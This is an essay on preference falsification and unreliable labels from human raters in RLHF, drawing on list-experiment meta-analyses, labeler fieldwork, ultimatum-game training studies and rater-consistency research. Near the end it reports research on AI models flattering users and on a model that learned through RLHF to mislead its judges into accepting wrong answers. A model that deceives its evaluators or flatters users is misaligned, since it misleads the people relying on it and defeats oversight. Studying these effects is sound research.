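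In a second version of the game, workers had to roll a six, and the website recorded the rolls. About 5% cheated, and the direct question produced roughly the right figure. The crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high. Most evaluations of these techniques have no record of what each person did, so they assume that the method yielding the most confessions is the most accurate. By that standard, the crosswise question would have been judged clearly better here. Treating the difference between a list estimate and a direct one as a measure of lying relies on the same assumption.

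### Why honesty scales don't settle it

A simpler approach would be to identify the people who shade their answers and discount what they say. Psychologists have built questionnaires for this, called social desirability scales or lie scales, which ask about conduct that sounds admirable but is unlikely. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* quotes the item "I never swear". Someone who claims many such virtues scores high, and the tester infers that they are probably faking.

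Some people really don't swear, so a high score on a social desirability scale doesn't always mean that someone is lying. *Why it is impossible to give the right response with social desirability*, from the German business school WHU, describes a job applicant whose high score one recruiter will take for lying and another for virtue. Research has increasingly found that the scales measure personality at least as much as faking, so a company that dropped its highest-scoring raters might lose its most conscientious ones.

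The scales also measure honesty as a fixed trait of the person, whereas the four conditions for sensitivity bias depend on the question and the audience. A researcher may readily admit to swearing but still hide her views on extinction from a skeptical head of department.

### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not. They analyzed the 264 that had a direct question for comparison and a predicted direction of bias. The table gives the average δ by topic. A positive δ means overreporting relative to the list estimate.

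| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average δ, in points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14.2 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 | 9 |
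| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1.0 | −8 to +6 | 16 |

The table follows the article's *Errata* where the two differ. The *Errata* corrects ten numbers and one sentence in the article's text, but none of the corrections changes a conclusion. For example, it changes the figure for prejudice about sexual orientation from +2 points to −1.0.

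Blair and colleagues summarize the bias as typically under 10 points, which fits some kinds of misreporting better than others. The average was −3.5 points across the 196 studies where researchers expected people to deny something, and +12 points across the 68 where they expected people to profess something. Almost a third of those 68 studies were of authoritarian regimes, so the difference may have more to do with dictatorships than with professing in general.

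The bias also varies widely around the average. For a new question about support for an authoritarian regime, the meta-analysis gives a 50% chance that the bias will fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points. Individual estimates in authoritarian countries went as high as 43 points.

The prejudice results surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide racist views. Respondents may have been frank, or the lists may have given them too little cover to change their answers. The estimates are also so noisy that some people could be hiding their views even though the average is near zero. Blair and colleagues claim only that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases.

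Blair and colleagues are less cautious about turnout. In the first American National Election Study, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. They conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of such errors and that faulty memory explains the rest. But their average estimate of the effect of sensitivity on reported turnout is 7 points, more than half of that 11-point gap, with an interval that runs from slightly below zero to 14. The data are compatible with sensitivity explaining anything from almost none of the error to all of it.

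### Where the gap is larger

Some results look much worse. Blair and colleagues themselves mention a review in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. This is easier to reconcile with a small δ than it first appears, because the review counts only people who have something to hide, while δ counts everyone. When people only deny and never falsely confess,

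δ = −π* × (share of those people who deny it)

If 4% of a population uses a drug and half of them deny it, δ is only −2 points. A survey can therefore be nearly right about the whole population even when most members of a small minority lie. This matters for AI because the views people have reason to hide may be rare.

Other large gaps apply to whole samples. Zhou (2019) reports that a direct question to Mississippi voters underestimated the vote against a 2011 constitutional amendment by more than 20 points. That error is measured against the official count, so some of it may come from an unrepresentative sample. In Nicaragua, 2.4% of respondents admitted to vote buying when asked directly, while indirect methods put the figure at 24.3%. That gap is near the extreme of the 19 vote-buying studies in the meta-analysis, where gaps ranged from −24 to +5 points.

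Health surveys since 2017 have also tended to find gaps above the meta-analysis's averages. Lépine and colleagues found gaps of 16 to 20 points for violence by partners. Bogler and colleagues found a gap of about 16 points for sexually transmitted infections and none for drinking alcohol in the past month. For paying or being paid for sex, direct questioning produced a figure about 8 points higher than indirect questioning did. They suggest that men in Tanzania may see such payment as proof that they can provide for a partner. The gap for being hit by a partner was 29 points among men and roughly zero among women. An outsider would have misjudged several of these questions when guessing which were sensitive, and for whom.

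### What to expect from raters and experts

The meta-analysis has no category for raters or AI experts. Its search for studies ended several years before OpenAI hired the labelers for InstructGPT, and it concentrated on topics that political scientists study. The method also fits these groups awkwardly, because a list needs a statement that is true or false of the respondent, while a rater chooses between two texts and an expert gives a percentage. A researcher would first have to turn the percentage into a statement such as "I think the chance of extinction is at least 10%".

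Any estimate of the gap therefore rests on analogy. Experts filling in an anonymous form risk embarrassment at most, so the closest topics in the table are the forms of prejudice, where the average bias was near zero. A gap of less than 10 points in the share of experts who admit to a particular view seems a reasonable guess, but the Tanzanian results are a reason not to assume its direction. Even a modest gap could affect a headline figure. If 10% of respondents privately hold a number above the reported median but enter one below it, the true median is higher, by an amount that depends on how widely the answers are spread.

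Raters whose work is reviewed are more like citizens questioned about an authoritarian government, although losing a contract is a far milder punishment than prison. About 25% of the Mechanical Turk workers cheated, but fewer than 5% admitted it when asked directly, which shows that people in this kind of job will hide things from a client on a large scale. But they were hiding misconduct that had earned them money. A rater who prefers the blunter of two answers about immigration has much less to hide, and one comparing two poems usually has nothing to hide. So the most likely pattern is no gap on most comparisons and a noticeable gap on the few where raters think they know what the client wants.

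These guesses are hard to check with a list experiment because there are too few people to survey. With typical lists and the 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question in 2023, a list experiment would be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeded about 5 points. With 40 people, the number of labelers for InstructGPT, the bias would have to exceed about 29 points. Matching the precision of a direct question to 2,000 people would take 28,000 respondents, but AI Impacts could find only about 20,000 researchers to invite.

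## Pressures on paid raters, and evidence that they change their answers

There may be too few raters for a good list experiment, but researchers know a fair amount about how raters work, and this helps them guess where raters face pressure. The four conditions for sensitivity bias come from survey research and concern the audience, what it can infer, which answer it wants and what happens if it gets a different one. They apply easily to labeling because, as Beck (2025) notes in *Improving Annotation Quality*, labeling closely resembles filling in a web survey. Raters are more likely to be exposed than survey respondents, because a company that pays for labels has to know at least which account produced them, while a survey can do without names.

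### Whom a rater has in mind

Raters are most likely to shape their answers to suit whoever checks their work. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. In Buenos Aires, reviewers confirmed or corrected the annotators' labels. In Sofia, a project manager looked over the pictures daily and sometimes called annotators into the office for a few hours when he wasn't satisfied. Annotators in this position know that the reviewer sees each label, and they learn from every correction which answer the reviewer wants. They lose time when they get an answer wrong, and the Sofia annotators were paid by the picture.

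The client is more remote. Raters may not know who it is or what the labels are for, so they have to infer its wishes from the instructions. The Buenos Aires company once competed for a contract by classifying vehicles at a gas station, and the prospective client let the team choose the categories. Several members worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," a quality analyst said. The company could have lost the contract over a bad guess, which would have affected the annotators only indirectly.

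Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk matter because they keep records on workers, though they have no stake in which of two answers about immigration a worker prefers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that, for a 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers mainly hired workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and looked for the most prolific among them. Anyone who hopes for such jobs has a reason to avoid complaints, whatever answer a particular client wants.

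Raters can also change their answers to protect their self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as fair-minded may choose the neutral answer on immigration because preferring the other one would embarrass her, even if nobody else could find out. Her discomfort doesn't depend on other people, so anonymity wouldn't remove it, and this isn't falsification in Kuran's sense.

The model's future users will never see a rater's label, so they can't hold it against her. She may still choose an answer for their sake, and would do so even if her ratings were secret. For instance, she may pick the more cautious medical advice because someone less careful than herself might rely on it.

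Raters may also change their answers when an AI reviews their work. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people in selection processes such as hiring presented themselves as more analytical when an AI assessed them, because they believed that AI particularly values this. If raters behave similarly, a company that replaces its human reviewers with a model may change which answers raters think are expected without relieving the pressure to give them.

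### How quality control can reward guessing

Quality control has to compare a label with something. On questions without a correct answer, that is usually somebody else's opinion.

When hiring raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' rankings with their own. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). An applicant could pass by sharing the researchers' views or by guessing them. Only guessing involves falsification, but the agreement score doesn't distinguish the two. Even if everyone who passes is sincere, the data will include few people who disagree with the researchers. In their 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers didn't filter workers by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

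Test questions with fixed answers work much like the cutoff. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labeling for subjective tasks, researchers first had 15 people label 19 quotes. Overall agreement was low to medium, but 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed on each of the four quotes that became test questions. Anyone who sincerely agreed with the one or two dissenters would get that question wrong. When the researchers later asked workers to rate statements about themselves, they promised that the answers would "not reflect on your performance", which they could not have promised about the test questions.

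Paying for agreement makes the incentive explicit. Suppose a vendor pays 10 cents whenever a rater's label matches that of another rater picked at random, and 70% of raters prefer the neutral answer to any question about immigration. A rater who prefers the blunter answer earns 3 cents on average for saying so, and 7 cents for marking the neutral one. Now give her 100 such comparisons, and suppose she sincerely prefers the neutral answer in 70 of them. If she answers honestly, she can expect

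70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58 matches

If she marks the neutral answer every time, she can expect 70. No other strategy does better, so she should never report a minority view.

Honesty lowers her agreement rate more if the vendor compares her with a majority. With nine other raters, the majority will favor the neutral answer about 90% of the time. The honest rater then matches the majority in about 66 of the 100 comparisons, while a rater who always picks the neutral answer matches it in about 90.

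If everyone reasons this way, every label will favor the neutral answer, even though 30% of raters privately prefer the other one. Two raters picked at random will always agree, whereas they would have agreed 58% of the time if they had answered honestly. A manager who measures quality by agreement will think the data have improved.

Pay for agreement gives raters a reason to change their answers only if they know they are in a minority. A rater with no idea what others prefer should treat her own reaction as evidence of their preferences. If she starts out thinking that every possible split of opinion is equally likely, and then finds that she prefers one of two poems, she should expect two-thirds of the others to prefer it too, so she can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. Pay for agreement is therefore most likely to distort labels on familiar controversies, where people already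 know which view is considered respectable.

The chance to earn another 4 cents can be treated as a source of sensitivity bias, although one could object that it is a financial incentive rather than social pressure. Blair and colleagues include fines among the costs that produce this bias, and whether the rater earns the 4 cents depends entirely on what other people think.

### What labelers say about their work

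The fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia gives some reason to doubt that labelers are hiding much. For one project, the Sofia team sorted faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories. The researchers found these categories far from straightforward and kept asking how the annotators could tell. Ali, who managed the project, said "Everything is clear!" and added that nobody on the team had brought him a question. Across the 24 interviews, Miceli and colleagues repeatedly heard that the labels were self-evident, and people who find the client's answer obvious have no different view to hide.

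Others gave up their view when the client disagreed. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and she concluded that "I had been wrong all along". She seems to have changed her mind, and if so, she would have given the client's opinion afterward even in a secret ballot.

There was pressure in the interviews too. The Sofia company's founder helped choose who spoke to the researchers, and many of its contractors wanted steadier work. Workers who said the job was easy and the instructions were clear may have said so because they depended on the company. These workers were also mostly labeling cars and faces, which gave them less to disagree about than a chatbot's answer on immigration would.

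Raters of language models get guidance on more sensitive topics. Futurism reported on safety guidelines that the magazine Inc. had obtained from Surge AI, whose subsidiary hires contractors to help train models such as Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Surge responded that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. Raters who work from such a document know which safety judgments the company wants, but it's unclear how many privately disagree.

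### Is following guidelines falsification?

A rater who applies guidelines she dislikes is doing her job. Similarly, an exam marker who gives an answer full marks because the mark scheme allows it isn't lying about what she thinks of it.

How far this defense applies depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about something the designers want to know, such as whether an answer is true or would offend the community. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave, like a small legislature, because they represent the public.

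A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" asks the rater to apply the designers' preferences rather than give her own opinion of the policy, so she can contradict that opinion without being insincere. InstructGPT's developers acknowledged this when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

Even then, she can falsify her belief about what the policy requires. Suppose the guidelines favor refusing dangerous medical requests, and a user asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen after a glass of wine. The rater thinks the rule doesn't cover this question, but she marks the refusal as better because her reviewer is strict. This is a small case of knowledge falsification, and it also hurts the designers, who might have agreed with her.

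The defense fails when the instructions ask for the rater's own judgment and she gives someone else's. In their 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", referring to helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater who set aside her own idea of harm would not have given them the judgment they asked for.

Many instructions don't make the rater's role clear. InstructGPT's labelers were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves labelers unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters disagree so often. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters can also be inconsistent without hiding anything.

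If a company asks raters which output fits its policy and later presents their answers as human preferences, the labels are misleading even if every rater was honest. Coyne calls this misattribution, and worries that developers could use it to shift responsibility for a model's behavior onto people who merely applied the developers' rules. A researcher who downloads the data and finds only "chosen" and "rejected" can't tell which question the raters were answering. So many raters who follow guidelines aren't being dishonest, but their labels still may not reveal what they prefer.

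### Teaching an AI to be fair

Experimental evidence from the ultimatum game suggests that people act differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

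In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), online participants played the responder. In the first experiment, 213 people each considered 24 offers to split $10, which gave them between $1 and $6. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These participants also saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

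The people who were training an AI accepted fewer of the offers that the study classed as unfair ($1 to $3). The article shows acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. There was no detectable difference for fair offers. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI also made no detectable difference.

These participants might just have wanted a generous opponent in the next session, so the second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. People training an AI for themselves accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.62 standard deviations, and those training one for others accepted fewer by about 0.69. The difference between the two training groups could easily have arisen by chance. Both groups also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers than the control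 group, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4.

The participants gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost about 5 cents on average. WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* refers to "a few bucks", which is far too high for these two experiments. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

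*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) is the fullest report of this work. The same change appeared across its five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, whether or not participants could benefit from the AI's training. The first session took about five minutes, but the change lasted. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants returned two or three days later and kept playing as they had before, even after learning that they were no longer training an AI.

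A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gave people a reason to accept unfair offers. In three experiments, some participants were told that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, which they or others would make in a later session. Accepting an unfair offer earned them money immediately, and could earn them more later if they made offers to an AI that had learned to accept stingy ones. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

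### Answering for show, or meaning it

The participants may have rejected unfair offers to look good to the researchers, who could see every choice. The mention of AI training may have suggested that the researchers hoped for fairness, and someone who rejects a low offer gives up little money to look principled. To check whether feeling watched explained the change, the researchers removed the webcam icon, and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer. The icon was therefore probably not the cause, but the participants still knew that someone was recording their choices.

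The participants may instead have answered sincerely, taking the question to be how an AI should treat people and thinking a good answer was worth 15 cents. They rejected just as many unfair offers when only strangers would face the AI, which supports this reading. People certainly try to teach algorithms when no one is watching. Treiman told a reporter that she swipes quickly past some videos so that social media will show her fewer like them, and that this habit gave her the idea for the experiments.

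But if participants had rejected offers only to teach an AI, they should have stopped once no AI was learning, and they didn't. The researchers think a habit had formed. They never asked participants about their motives, and Kool has suggested that being told about the training may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said. The sincere explanation fits the first session a little better than the cynical one, and habit is the simplest explanation for the second session.

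Whether the change is a distortion also depends on what the AI is supposed to learn. The control group provides better data for predicting how people bargain, but the people who knew they were training an AI may provide better data on how people want an AI to bargain. Treiman gives the example of people who drive with unusual care because a self-driving car is learning from them. In St. Louis, where drivers often run yellow lights, a car that learned only from careful driving might be more dangerous. Chatbot developers mostly ask raters to judge answers rather than to behave naturally, so a rater who thinks about how the model ought to act is often doing what the developers want.

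The persistence is more troublesome, because it would complicate a simple check for falsification. A company could ask its raters to relabel the same answers and promise not to use the new labels for training. If the labels matched, the training purpose would seem to have made no difference, even if the raters were only keeping up a habit formed on the job.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

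No published study seems to have given RLHF raters a list experiment or compared their labels with and without an audience. The closest is an image-labeling experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025).

Almog recruited 220 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to identify blurred images in 50 rounds. In each round, participants chose among 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They received a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call afterward to find out whether they had won. Half knew from the start that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

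Those who expected the review were 4.5 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were also 55% more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable. The review did not affect their pay, and Almog was a stranger they had no reason to expect to meet again. They accepted a lower chance of a bonus, worth about 14 cents on average, apparently to avoid looking dependent on a machine. Since Almog warned people about the call when recruiting them, those who most disliked being observed had probably stayed away, so the effect could be larger among online workers in general.

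This shows that an audience can make paid labelers give worse labels, even when a correct answer exists and earns them money. It is weaker evidence of which way a rater would lean on a contested question, because the caller was interested in how often participants took the AI's advice and, unlike many reviewers at data vendors, had no view on what participants should answer.

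## Labels that look falsified but are not

A rater falsifies a preference only when she hides a different private view. A rater who prefers the more neutral of two answers about immigration in her label may have no opinion about them, or may have formed one only while reading them. She may understand "better" differently from the developer, sincerely enjoy answers that agree with her, or believe something false that the model told her. Her label could mislead the developer in any of these cases, but a secret ballot would not reveal a different preference.

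### No view at all

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. For example, a rater comparing two nearly identical greetings may have no preference, but she picks one because the interface requires a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that the answers people gave to the same political question months apart could be almost unrelated. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The second motive is a social pressure, but it leads them to invent a view rather than hide one.

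Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two existing data sets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots about topics they chose and rated the replies. They saw up to four opening replies at a time and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about child trafficking marked the top. Raters were to follow their own values in between.

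Ghafouri and colleagues called two ratings inconsistent if the same person gave them to very similar prompts and they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the chatbot's replies differed in 71 of the 136 pairs, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

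The cleaner evidence is a subset of 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what seemed to have gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No view | 25 | 36.5 |
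| View formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 |
| Careless reading or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 |

The third group includes someone who gave 91 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into the first group. This was partly a result of the method, since the researchers looked for cases where they couldn't think of any preference the rater might be expressing. But the raters may have been expressing one, because PRISM participants compared several opening replies at once, and a greeting could have scored 100 beside clumsy replies and 10 beside better ones. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent.

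Only four of the 44 concerned political or moral questions, and none of those four went into the "no view" group. The evidence for non-attitudes therefore comes mostly from small talk and simple facts, where a rater has little reason to falsify anything.

### A view formed on the spot

Some people have no preference until they are asked, and then form one from whatever seems relevant. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It can depend on the form of the question. For example, people may choose A over B when comparing them directly but rate B higher when judging each separately.

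A PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot replied that it had no strong opinion. The participant rated this reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can look balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the rater has in mind. A rater who prefers the neutral answer on immigration at first and the blunter one a few days later may be wavering in the same way, rather than hiding a preference to please someone.

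Preferences that vary with context still contain information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training a model on it can be reasonable. However, a weak preference is hard to distinguish from no preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They favored the same answer in 68% of the repeated pairs. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

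Two quite different explanations fit the overall figure. Leaving ties aside, suppose people had a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and otherwise picked at random. They would then agree with their earlier choices in

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of pairs

Now suppose instead that they had a mild preference in every pair, which led them to pick the same answer 80% of the time. They would agree with themselves whenever they followed the preference twice or went against it twice:

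0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs

Asking twice shows that the choices are unstable, but many more repetitions would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

Rewording the question tests more directly whether people form their views on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version that used different technical terms.

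A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of these decisions is debatable. The pair consisted of a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and a request for detailed steps that left out that reassurance. A rater could reasonably find the second prompt more worrying.

The wording of the instructions can also change the labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators, even though the annotators considered the tasks equivalent. Agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

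### The verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

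They then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and checking whether most scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%. The published figure is close to 28 of 150, so it seems to be the sum of the two comparisons, although only the first involves filtering out inconsistent raters. Changing 11% of verdicts about harm would still matter to a developer.

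The filter may not keep the better raters. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so someone who gives every prompt about children roughly 90 will have a lower inconsistency score than someone who reads closely and separates the mild from the severe.

The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, so dropping them would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The study did not test for social pressure, so several explanations are possible. Some raters may have been careless, or more tolerant and more attentive to detail. Others may have marked everything on a sensitive theme as harmful to look responsible. Those raters would seem strict and consistent, so the filter would keep them.

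### Defending a choice they never made

A developer might try to check a label by asking the rater to explain it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reliable such explanations are by adapting an experiment on choice blindness, which is the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

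Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from a public set of Anthropic's training comparisons. After some of their choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, and the one they had chosen was no longer visible.

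Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

But most participants did not defend the switched answer so specifically. Wu used AI models to trace the content of each written reason, then checked their classifications by hand:

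| What the participant wrote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the switch | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the switched answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The people in the third row seem to have remembered what they liked, which suggests that they had a preference when they chose. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. They may have understood it only later, or they may have noticed the switch at the time and kept quiet because they did not want to contradict a client's website, which would be self-censorship.

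Wu argues that this distinction doesn't matter for training, because a rater who notices an error but doesn't object leaves the same bad label as one who misses it. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy, since more privacy might help people speak up but wouldn't improve their memory.

Participants' original choices were recorded correctly before the switch, so the experiment does not show that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong. Wu's results mainly show that a rater's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that she made it, let alone made it sincerely.

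### The same word, read differently

Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and asks what to do with its leftover medicine. One answer mostly consoles her, and the other mostly explains how to dispose of the pills. Two raters choosing the "more helpful" answer may disagree even though both report their real views, because one judges which answer is more comforting and the other judges which is more informative.

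If raters define a term differently, asking them again would not reveal the problem, because each would apply their own definition again and give the same answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of chatbot answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Yet individual raters were highly consistent when they were later shown the same pair in reverse order. This would be expected if each had their own definition of "similar", though raters with the same definition could also disagree about particular texts. The raters had no obvious reason to falsify these ratings.

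Raters can also differ in what they expect the model to do with their label. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by choosing between faster and more cautious driving. Some first watched the car drive well, while others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution.

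The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group of 46, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. A third group, which saw no video, did not differ significantly from either. The clips that participants compared showed only legal driving, so seeing the crash probably changed their belief about whether the car could safely imitate the faster clip. Someone who thinks a fast maneuver is good driving, but too risky for this car to learn, isn't hiding a preference when she rejects it.

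### Raters who like flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One proposed cause is that raters reward it. A rater might ask a chatbot about her plan to open a café and pick the answer that calls the plan brilliant over one that questions the rent. If she enjoys the praise, she would pick the same answer in private, so her label accurately records what she likes, although it may not record what would help her.

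Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence that this liking for flattery is sincere. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the models that the researchers had trained on PRISM ratings, which were also more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Hiding the models' identities removed any reason to favor one out of loyalty. However, the preferred models also wrote longer answers, so participants may have preferred them for reasons other than flattery.

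Raters do not seem to prefer agreement in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI model to place each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it.

| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
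|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this agreement was deserved because the user was right. Where the user had made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and it was slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors have no employer checking their votes. The preference for undeserved agreement was therefore strongest among the raters with the least reason to please anyone, which fits sincere liking better than falsification.

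The comparison can't show whether the annotators for Community Alignment disliked such agreement or thought they were supposed to dislike it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the three projects recruited different people, showed them different examples and gave them different roles. A rater who privately enjoys flattery but marks it down because a reviewer expects balance would be falsifying her preference, though her labels might improve the chatbot.

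### Raters misled by the model

A rater can also mark a wrong answer as right because the model has convinced her. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), which tested models that are now several generations old. People had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers used for the comparison before RLHF and 65% afterward, although the model had barely become more accurate. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

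The judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had good reason to report what they believed. More privacy would not have changed their verdicts, though more time or better evidence might have.

Critics later examined the code and found that the training setup made honest success very difficult. The model received so little of each story that nearly nine in ten questions were unanswerable, and the reward model received none of it. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model and different prompts, training raised accuracy to about 70%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately given the reward model flaws to imitate judges who can't check everything.

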